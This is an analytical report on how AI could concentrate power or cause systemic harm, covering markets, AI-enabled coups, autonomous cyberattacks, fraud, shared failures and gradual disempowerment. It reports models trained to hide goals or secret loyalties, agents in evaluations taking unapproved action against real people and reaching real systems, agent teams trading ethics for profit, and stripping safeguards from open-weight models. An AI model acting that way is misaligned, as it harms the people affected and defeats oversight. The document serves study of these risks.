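If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the new firm has 30%, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. The index is 10,000 for a market with one firm and 100 for a market with a hundred equal firms. The US Department of Justice's merger guideline, *Guideline 1*, classifies a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant.

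Cloud computing falls below that threshold. Synergy's market-share figures give an index of about 1,360, down from at least 1,435 a year earlier. Chip manufacturing scores close to 10,000 because one company makes almost all the chips. Cloud computing's moderate score is only partly reassuring, because the competing providers depend on that same manufacturer.

Market shares are also a poor measure of how easily customers could switch suppliers. A hospital that has connected an AI assistant to its records, trained its staff to use it and checked its answers for safety would have to repeat much of that work to switch. Companies that already provide email, search or office software can add AI to products their customers use every day, so a rival with a slightly better model may not win many of those customers.

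### Close rivals, cheaper models and copying

The leading models are close in quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares them using Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, ahead of xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). On Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means it would win about 53% of votes between the two. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, had 1,424 points and would win about 39% of votes against Anthropic. But votes on single answers are weak evidence about long professional tasks, where the differences may be larger.

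Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The rate varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a harder one, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold.

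Some customers are taking advantage of this. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of software company Kong as saying in July that use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, because anyone with enough computing power can run them. From January to May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a similar estimate of four to seven months from a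 British government institute. Models small enough for a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A company that stopped improving its model would therefore soon offer little that customers could not get elsewhere.

Developers who are behind can catch up partly by distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to many questions and training their own model to produce similar ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that developers distilled into smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

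Distilling a model does not require enormous amounts of data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax, a Chinese company, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI doubts that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. It roughly guesses that distillation gives broadly similar abilities for several times less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copied models may also do well mainly on popular benchmarks, and they need further training by trial and error to reason well in new settings. The owner of a very capable model can also refuse to sell access to it, which leaves rivals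 with no answers to copy.

Other ways of catching up help both small and well-funded developers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But well-funded companies can copy ideas from smaller ones just as easily, especially when the smaller ones publish their models.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July 2026, suggests that a company with less money can get closer to the frontier than Epoch AI expected in April. *Kimi K3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, places the model third on a broad index of model quality, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It attributes the model's strength mainly to good work on data, algorithms and training, and little of it to distillation. Even so, following closely is easier than leading. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023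 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

### Why falling prices need not spread power

Training a model of a given quality can get cheaper even as training the best model gets more expensive. Davidson and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls threefold each year. Suppose that the best model costs $100 million to train today. In three years, matching it would cost about $3.7 million, which many universities could afford. But if spending at the frontier grew 2.5-fold a year, the best model would then cost about $1.6 billion, and fewer organizations could build it than can build the best model today.

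Much useful work, such as transcribing a clinic's notes, does not require the best AI model, but a weaker model is a disadvantage in a contest. A bank that defends itself with last year's AI may still lose to an attacker with this year's, and the same applies to armies, traders and political campaigns.

Having more chips is another advantage, even over rivals with a good open-weight model. If AI becomes 13 times cheaper to run, a company with a hundred times more chips than its rival can still run a hundred times more copies. It can use them to test more research ideas, search more software for flaws or handle more customers. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI.

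Customers benefit from a supplier's lower costs only if the supplier has to pass them on. A business that can easily switch suppliers can demand a lower price, but one that has built its work around a single assistant may keep paying the old price. Buyers have moved to cheaper models for routine tasks, which suggests that many can still switch. The evidence for lasting dominance is therefore much stronger for chipmakers than for model developers.

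### AI-enabled coups

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to produce the goods they tax. Any of these groups can refuse. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the US attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the outcry over the resignations helped to force Nixon from office.

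Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could do the work of people who might refuse to help someone seize power, which would remove their refusal as a check. They describe three ways a small group could use such AI to take over a state.

One risk is that military robots could be openly loyal to a leader. An army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear instructions for when the two conflict. If the head of state then gave an illegal order, the robots might follow it. This could lead to a coup even if nobody intended one when buying the robots. Rivalry with another country could push an army to deploy them before it had decided how they should handle such conflicts.

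Another danger is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to serve the head's own interests while appearing to serve everyone. If the company used that model to develop its successors, it could build the same loyalty into them, and some of them could eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals, though Davidson and colleagues considered such deception, as of 2025, basic and easy to detect. They also cite an experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams with access to its training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Inspections may therefore detect secret loyalties if companies give inspectors enough access.

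The remaining route to concentrated power is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A few executives or officials with such access could have the AI plan their strategy, find legal loopholes or break into military systems. They would not have to control a whole army, since small groups have seized power when other forces did not intervene. About 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

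All three routes, in the authors' view, require AI much more advanced than that of April 2025, able to surpass top experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. This is a lower bar than beating the best humans at nearly everything, and some of the steps need less:

| Step | What AI would have to do | Is superhuman AI necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch critics and enforce laws selectively | Read and sort records cheaply | No |
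| Replace officials who might refuse | Do office work reliably | No |
| Replace soldiers | Control robots that can patrol and fight | No, but robots would have to improve greatly |
| Seize an army's machines | Find flaws faster than defenders fix them | Only in hacking |
| Hide a loyalty from skilled inspectors | Do expert AI research, with a lead over the inspectors | Probably only in AI research |
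| Design and build an army in secret | Do nearly all research and factory work | Yes |

AI has advanced furthest in hacking. GPT-6 Astra can turn known software flaws into attacks, but that is still very different from taking over many military systems at once. Also, no army yet has enough autonomous machines for anyone to seize a country with them.

The argument is weakest on exclusive access. If several companies have similar models, opponents of a coup can use AI too. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs and government control to reduce the number of frontier developers. But in their footnotes they count only four groups that trained models near the frontier between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since then.

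They answer that a short lead could become decisive once AI can do AI research by itself. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after that. A company four months ahead would then have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, an early model that could barely hold a conversation. If progress continues at its present speed, the same lead would give it little advantage. Much of the dispute therefore depends on a forecast of how much automated research would speed up progress. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that AI's help with its own research was perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years.

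Comparisons between public models can also understate a lead. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and could keep the most dangerous ones to themselves for longer.

### States that no longer need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could concentrate power without anyone planning a coup. Most states depend on people's work for their revenue, so they gain from schools and hospitals that keep people productive. If AI did most of the work, that revenue would come from AI and its owners, and a government would gain less by looking after everyone else. Income would also shift from workers to the owners of capital. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this with states that neglect their citizens because their wealth comes from natural resources instead of taxes on labour.

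AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens' work without being superhuman. It would only have to do most jobs about as well as ordinary workers and at a lower price. Employment data up to late 2026 show nothing close to that, so governments still have strong reasons to keep people healthy and employed. But their dependence could weaken slowly, and people could lose influence as it does. Some researchers call this "gradual disempowerment".

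Norway earns a great deal from oil and still provides well for its citizens, in part because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. A democracy with rich AI companies could likewise tax them and share the money. But the comparison is limited because Norwegians still staff their country's police, army and hospitals, and could bring it to a halt by striking. If AI took over those jobs, citizens could still vote but could no longer exert pressure by withholding their work.

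### Surveillance, courts and elections

Surveillance requires less capable AI than anything else in the coup argument. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Suppose an official can read 500 messages a day. Reading 50 million a day would take 100,000 officials, any of whom might leak the programme or refuse to take part. If a model could read a message for a hundredth of a cent, the same work would cost $5,000 a day. Falling prices weaken a dominant company but make this kind of control easier. Open-weight models also make it easier, because no supplier can cut off a government that has downloaded one.

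China is the main example of such surveillance. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2019 overview by the researcher Xiao Qiang of how new technology had increased the Chinese state's ability to monitor its population. The tools of that time, such as face recognition, each did one job, so a state does not need general-purpose AI, let alone superhuman AI, to watch people on a large scale. It is harder to tell how much power these tools added, because China had censors and informers long before them. General-purpose AI could also interpret what is written and said, which used to require people.

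Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies. A more realistic danger there is that elected leaders will remove the limits on their own power. Davidson and colleagues list Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as relatively mature democracies where this has happened. It can be reversed. Poland's governing party, for example, lost power in the 2023 election.

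Competition law also restrains companies, but slowly. Large antitrust cases often take years, while the leading models change every few months. In the United States a monopoly is legal unless the company behaves anti-competitively, so a company that won its monopoly by building a better model might not be breaking any law.

Courts and elections work only if people count votes honestly and if police and officials act on judges' rulings, including those the government dislikes. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about leaders replacing staff in bodies meant to check them, such as electoral commissions. An AI system that put a leader's instructions above a court order could remove that check even if it were no more capable than a competent clerk.

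## Cyberattacks, fraud and failures shared by many systems

A criminal may only need AI that is very good at one kind of work, while taking over a state would require AI that can do many. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that, if AI capabilities stay uneven, the first harms to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. AI can also harm many people at once even when no criminal is involved. If most hospitals in a country use the same model to sort emergency calls, one fault can affect all of them on the same day.

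### The falling cost of a cyberattack

To steal a company's data, an attacker usually has to find a weakness, use it to get in, and then move from one system to the next. This used to take skilled people a lot of time, but AI agents can now do much of it alone, at least on test networks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The designers had planted a way into earlier test networks but not into this one, so the models had to find their own.

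The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If attempts on real companies cost the same, a thousand would cost $168,000. An attacker who made $50,000 from each success would profit even if only four succeeded.

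Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important differences between the test network and those of real companies. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can work their way through a well-protected network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside or avoid detection.

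AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against helping hackers. OpenAI gives the public a version with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive one for approved security users. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. However, AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the latest jumps in capability.

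These jumps have been large. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it found that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. The estimate from the previous November was a doubling every eight months, which implied less than threefold growth in a year.

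The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still solved none in the hardest group, "Elite".

### Attacks on real organisations

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use automated tools that security testers built to check clients' defences. They run these tools on cheap open-weight models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers. Someone reportedly used one of these tools to break into the European Commission in October.

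The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. AI agents search for them faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. In minutes, they can find a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Current tools are also easy to detect because they generate so much suspicious activity, although future ones may be stealthier.

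Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has recorded a similar rise. Its summary of recent data leaks, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), counts the reports the commission received of unauthorised access to personal data.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
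| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (1–16) | 830 | 51.9 |

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the whole previous financial year. The 830 reports from the first 16 days of October equal two thirds of that total. Many people were affected by more than one leak, so the cumulative count since April is 260 million, about twice Japan's population.

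It is unclear how much of this rise is due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese figures, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the commission's table does not count those attacks separately. The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks, because when a company outsources its data processing and the supplier is breached, both may report it. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such cases have become more common. But the count also leaves out finance and telecommunications. The rise in Japan came soon after the one that the NCSC describes, so a common cause is plausible but not proven.

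### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, although both can use the same models (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as access to a machine, and can keep trying until it does. Defenders often cannot tell whether a change has made them safer. They also work on live systems, where a faulty update or bad firewall rule can shut down the business they are protecting. People therefore have to approve many defensive actions, which slows defenders down.

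AI could give defenders an advantage because a software developer can use it to search its own code for flaws before attackers see the code, and one fix can protect every user. In November, NCSC head Richard Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, cites more than a thousand fixes to the Linux kernel in a single month. Many of the flaws AI finds have existed for years, so removing them should leave attackers with fewer easy targets.

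A fix protects only those who install it, though, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. For a flaw that attackers learn about from the fix, roughly

days exposed = days until installation − days until a working attack exists

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install a fix. If attackers need 30 days to develop an attack, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts that to one day, the hospital is exposed for 19 days, even though the developer has done its job. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks makes the second case realistic. The hospital could close the gap by installing fixes within a day, but it would then have less time to check that they do not disrupt patient care.

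Attackers therefore probably gain more now, but defenders could gain more after a period of repair, especially if they get early access to the strongest models. That advantage would not reach everyone. A bank with a large security team might end up safer than before AI, while a small clinic whose equipment no longer gets updates might stay exposed for years. Repair also has no fixed end, because developers keep writing new code, and much more of it with AI's help.

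### Fraud and biological misuse

AI lowers the cost of fraud in a similar way. A scam is worth attempting if

chance of success × money gained > cost of the attempt

If one scam call in 2,000 succeeds and a human caller costs $5 per call, the scam is profitable only when a victim loses more than $10,000. If an AI voice costs 10 cents per call, that threshold falls to $200, so people with small savings become worth targeting too. But criminals still need bank accounts to receive the money and ways to hide where it went, and AI may help less with those.

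Nobody has a reliable figure for how much money people have lost to AI-assisted fraud. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Losses are hard to measure partly because a victim may never learn whether the voice on the phone was cloned. Total fraud losses don't show how much AI has added, since many of those scams would have worked without it.

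For biological weapons, the evidence comes mainly from developers' own assessments. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. These results do not show that a novice could succeed, but they justify caution because a single success could kill a great many people. Safeguards are harder to maintain on specialised biological models that anyone can download. AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training by users might undo the protection.

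### When many organisations fail together

Suppose that ten firms process a country's card payments, and that each firm's AI system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is so small that it would practically never happen. If all ten firms use the same model and every failure comes from that model, they all fail together on 1% of days, or three to four times a year. Even if only a tenth of each firm's failures come from the shared model, all ten fail together on about one day in a thousand.

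| Source of failures | At least one firm fails | All ten fail | Average number of firms failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% of days | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1 |
| One tenth shared | 8.7% of days | 0.1% of days | 0.1 |
| All shared | 1% of days | 1% of days | 0.1 |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, so a firm that looks only at its own record will not notice the danger. Customers can pay through another firm when one fails, but shops may have to close if all ten fail at once. The shared cause could be an outage, a successful attack on the supplier, or an error that the model repeats at every firm.

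Sharing a model also has advantages. A large supplier can afford better engineers, and one correction reaches every customer. If the shared model failed on 0.1% of days, each firm would have a tenth as many failures as before, but the firms would still all fail at the same time. Many firms would reasonably accept that, because most of the harm from a joint failure falls on people outside the firm.

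A backup can greatly reduce the risk if it fails independently of the main system. If the backup also fails on 1% of days, the ten firms would all stop on only 0.01% of days, about once in 27 years. A second product built on the same model would not help if the model were at fault. Human staff can also serve as a backup, but only if they have kept the skills to do the work.

### Agents that interact

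Systems can also fail together because they react to one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses an electricity grid with AI agents as one of its main examples. If thousands of agents buy power whenever it gets cheap, they may all buy at once and make the price jump, even though each is doing what its owner wants. Agents that set prices might also learn to avoid undercutting one another without agreeing to. These are scenarios rather than observed events, but they show why testing each agent alone can miss a risk.

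Experiments with teams of agents support that concern. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on simulated work. *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics in all twelve tasks, ten of which drew on real US enforcement cases. On a task about profits from loans, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35. A company that measures only profit would tend to choose the team.

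*Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* attributes this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for others. If so, making one agent responsible for safety might help, and it would be easy to try. The study covered only consulting and software tasks, though, so teams doing other work may behave differently.

Agents that work for different people may need another remedy, because nobody coordinates them. If every household's agent tried to store as much water as possible before a drought, the supply could run out sooner. A single agent allocating water for the whole city could balance everyone's needs and might waste less in normal times. But it would be a shared point of failure, as in the payments example, so the city would need a separate way to keep the taps running if the agent failed.

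Single agents have also caused trouble outside their tests. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. AISI found that agents in one of its own routine tests had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. If companies connect such agents to suppliers and customers, one agent's mistake could spread well beyond the firm that deployed it.

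## Whether separate harms can add up to a collapse or a loss of human influence

Societies have lived through mass unemployment, crime waves and widespread propaganda, but rarely all at once. If AI worsened several of these problems at the same time, each could make the others harder to fix. For example, a hospital hit by a cyberattack can fall back on paper records and its doctors' judgement. If the doctors have lost some of their skills through years of relying on AI, the same attack will harm more patients.

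Two theories extend this reasoning to whole societies. In one, harms build up until civilisation collapses. In the other, people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a collapse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count either outcome as an existential catastrophe only if people can never recover from it. They also stress that each step towards a permanent loss needs its own evidence, so showing that AI can cause severe disruption does not show that it can end a civilisation.

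### How small harms could lead to collapse

Researchers have mostly pictured an AI catastrophe as one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superhuman system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and sets an accumulative hypothesis beside it. It resembles climate change, where each emission is minor but the total is not. The argument runs as follows:

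1. Many different AI systems cause local harms, such as lost jobs, fake news and security breaches.
2. These harms spread through the links between economic, political and military systems, although each AI system reaches only some of them.
3. The harms make one another worse.
4. As they build up, the society gets worse at correcting them.
5. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would survive sets off failures from which this one never recovers.

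No AI system has to seek power for separate harms to add up to a collapse or a loss of human influence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that such risks can arise even when every system works as its designers intended.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fakes have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, while distrust keeps governments from restoring order or working together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

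The early steps are plausible, but the scenario gives little support to the last one. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is unclear how much the earlier harms contributed. Past civilisations have also collapsed without ruining humanity's future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic also showed that connected economies can recover. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a working paper on why capitalism has survived its crises, reports that the American contraction of 2020 lasted two months.

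The accumulative hypothesis does not require superhuman AI. Kasirzadeh writes mainly about very advanced systems but thinks the core argument also holds for narrower ones with extreme capabilities in particular areas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competence AI needs for this kind of risk as "variable". The 2040 scenario does require AI more capable than today's, because its systems maintain and develop themselves, which leaves few new jobs for people.

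### How people could lose influence without a collapse

Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that replacing people with AI would weaken this incentive, as well as the tools people use to control institutions directly, such as voting and choosing what to buy.

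Firms that use cheaper AI would outcompete those that employ people. Workers would earn a smaller share of income, so their spending would have less effect on what firms produce. The state would also depend less on its citizens, as *The Intelligence Curse* argues.

In the past, a group that adopted ideas harmful to its own survival tended to shrink or lose out to other groups, and the ideas declined with it. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the culture, culture would lose this check, because such ideas could spread without holding anyone back economically.

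In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how people typically respond to the concern that they could lose their economic power to automation. They first reply that the state will redistribute income. If Kulveit objects that the state may become less responsive, they put their trust in culture and democratic institutions. If culture may drift too, they look for an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three safeguards rely on institutions needing people, so they could weaken together.

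This theory depends on more capable AI than the accumulative hypothesis does, because it assumes machines that outcompete people in most roles. Such machines could still be short of superhuman, but they would have to outcompete people in many roles that require expert judgement, and AI has not yet displaced people on anything like that scale.

People could start to lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, suggests that people working alone will first face competition from people working with AI. If the work people do with AI reflects their values less faithfully than the work they do alone, important decisions could drift away from what people want.

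Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that all humans would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by Davidson, points out that if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and computers and could tax anything that AI earned. They would also influence what culture AI produced, because they would be the customers with money. It is especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AI did what they wanted. Davidson guesses that all humans losing influence while AI reliably follows instructions is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

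This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It is less reassuring for the majority who own little, since they would depend on the owners or the state to share. Legal ownership also protects people only while courts and police enforce it, and formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's king still appoints the prime minister, for example, but does not choose the person. But British monarchs lost their power partly through a civil war and a revolution, which suggests that people may notice such a loss and fight over it.

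### A toy model of damage and repair

Both theories depend on how a society's capacity for repair changes as damage grows. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Let D be the total damage to a society. New harm adds h every year, and the society repairs a share r of the damage:

yearly change in D = h − r × D

If r stays at 0.2, damage grows until repairs match new harm, which happens at D = h/0.2. With h = 1, damage settles at 5, however long the harm continues. In this case, small harms add up to a lasting burden but not a collapse.

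The result changes if r depends on D:

| Share repaired each year | Damage settles at, if h = 0.9 | Damage settles at, if h = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: r = 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Damage weakens repair: r = 0.2 − 0.01D | 6.8 | Never settles |
| Society responds: r = 0.2 + 0.01D | 3.8 | 4.5 |

When damage weakens repair, the society repairs 0.2D − 0.01D² a year. Repair peaks at 1 a year, when D is 10, so it can never keep up with new harm of 1.1 a year. Raising the yearly harm from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore turns a stable burden into one that grows without limit.

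The same version shows how an ordinary shock could cause a collapse. With h = 0.9, damage normally settles at 6.8, but if a shock pushes it above 13.2, the society repairs less each year than new harm adds, and damage keeps growing. The closer h is to 1, the smaller the shock has to be:

| Yearly harm (h) | Damage settles at | Shock that causes a collapse | Time to repair half of a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|
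| 0.75 | 5 | More than 10 | About 7 years |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | More than 6.3 | About 11 years |
| 0.96 | 8 | More than 4 | About 17 years |

### Protest, conflict and reform

In August 2026, Jedlička objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both theories include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm leads to more harm. In the toy model, this means that damage weakens repair but cannot provoke a response. Jedlička thinks the theories leave people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance.

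The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and union action such as the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers affected by AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

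Countries will also respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger social security and workers' rights, to absorb job losses better than the United States. If so, one country could fail without all the others failing, and the others could learn from it. Warnings may also prevent a loss of human influence, because people who expect it can act before AI is capable of causing it.

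The objection is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, leaves open when corrective feedback stops containing the damage, and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though the government responds by increasing it. But neither theory explains in any detail why resistance would fail. Both need to, because a strong enough response keeps damage stable in the toy model even at h = 1.1.

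Banking offers evidence that societies can get better at repair. Ova measures the time between the start of widespread bank failures and a government measure protecting deposits across the system. The gap was 816 days in the crisis of 1930–33, 18 days in 2008 and two days in 2023. Depositors lost roughly $1.3 billion in the 1930–33 crisis and nothing in 2023.

Part of this improvement came from inventing deposit protection, which governments could then reuse. Banking crises in rich countries have also been more frequent since 1973 than in the decades after the Second World War, so the harm may have grown along with the ability to repair it. Ova thinks the most doubtful assumption is that lessons from one kind of crisis carry over to new kinds. Harm from AI may be one of these new kinds.

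The long survival of capitalism also does not prove that it will survive AI. Ova counts fifteen occasions since 1848 when people announced capitalism's final crisis, and it survived them all. But even if the chance of collapse had been 18% each time, it would still have survived all fifteen about one time in twenty.

### When the response itself weakens

Resistance often works because someone needs the people who resist. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI partly because studios could not easily replace them. If AI could write equally popular scripts, a strike would cost the studios little. Gradual disempowerment would therefore harm people and also weaken their ability to resist it.

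Competition can block reform even where most people want it. A government that reserved jobs for people might lose trade or military strength to a rival that automated everything. Likewise, a company that keeps its staff out of loyalty may go bankrupt.

The threat of revolt could fade too. In Ova's model, which builds on work by Acemoglu and Robinson, elites share income only as much as they must to prevent a revolution. If AI-run police could suppress any uprising, elites would have less reason to share. Governments can do a lot to share income. Before taxes and benefits, incomes are about equally unequal in the United States and Finland, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 that one person has it all. After taxes and benefits, the figures are 0.395 and 0.273.

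Ova's model also implies that people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and only for about four to nine years, because they get used to their new conditions. A slow decline might never provoke them. Personalised news feeds make revolt even harder, since a million people can share a grievance without knowing it. These results are theoretical, and past events have differed from what such models predicted. But Jedlička also accepts that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

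The society in the toy model could therefore begin with a strong response and lose it later. Suppose h is 1.1 and damage has settled at 4.5 because people respond to it. If they then lost their bargaining power, and damage began to weaken repair instead, the society would repair only 0.7 a year at that level. Damage would grow again and never settle.

Davidson sees an advantage in the process being slow, because people would have time to understand the problem and could use AI to help solve it. That is convincing as long as people act while institutions still need them. Institutions do need them in late 2026, so the case for expecting a response is strong now, but it would weaken if AI took over most jobs.

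### Measuring which feedback is stronger

The most direct test would be to track repeated shocks of the same kind. After each cyberattack on a hospital, for example, researchers could record how many patients it affected and how long normal care took to return. If recovery got faster as attacks became more common, the response would be outpacing the damage, but if it got slower, the damage would probably be weakening the ability to recover. Other threats would need separate records because, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) stresses, resilience is always resilience to a particular threat.

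Researchers would also have to multiply the number of shocks by the harm from each, because a country that recovers twice as fast but suffers four times as many attacks is worse off.

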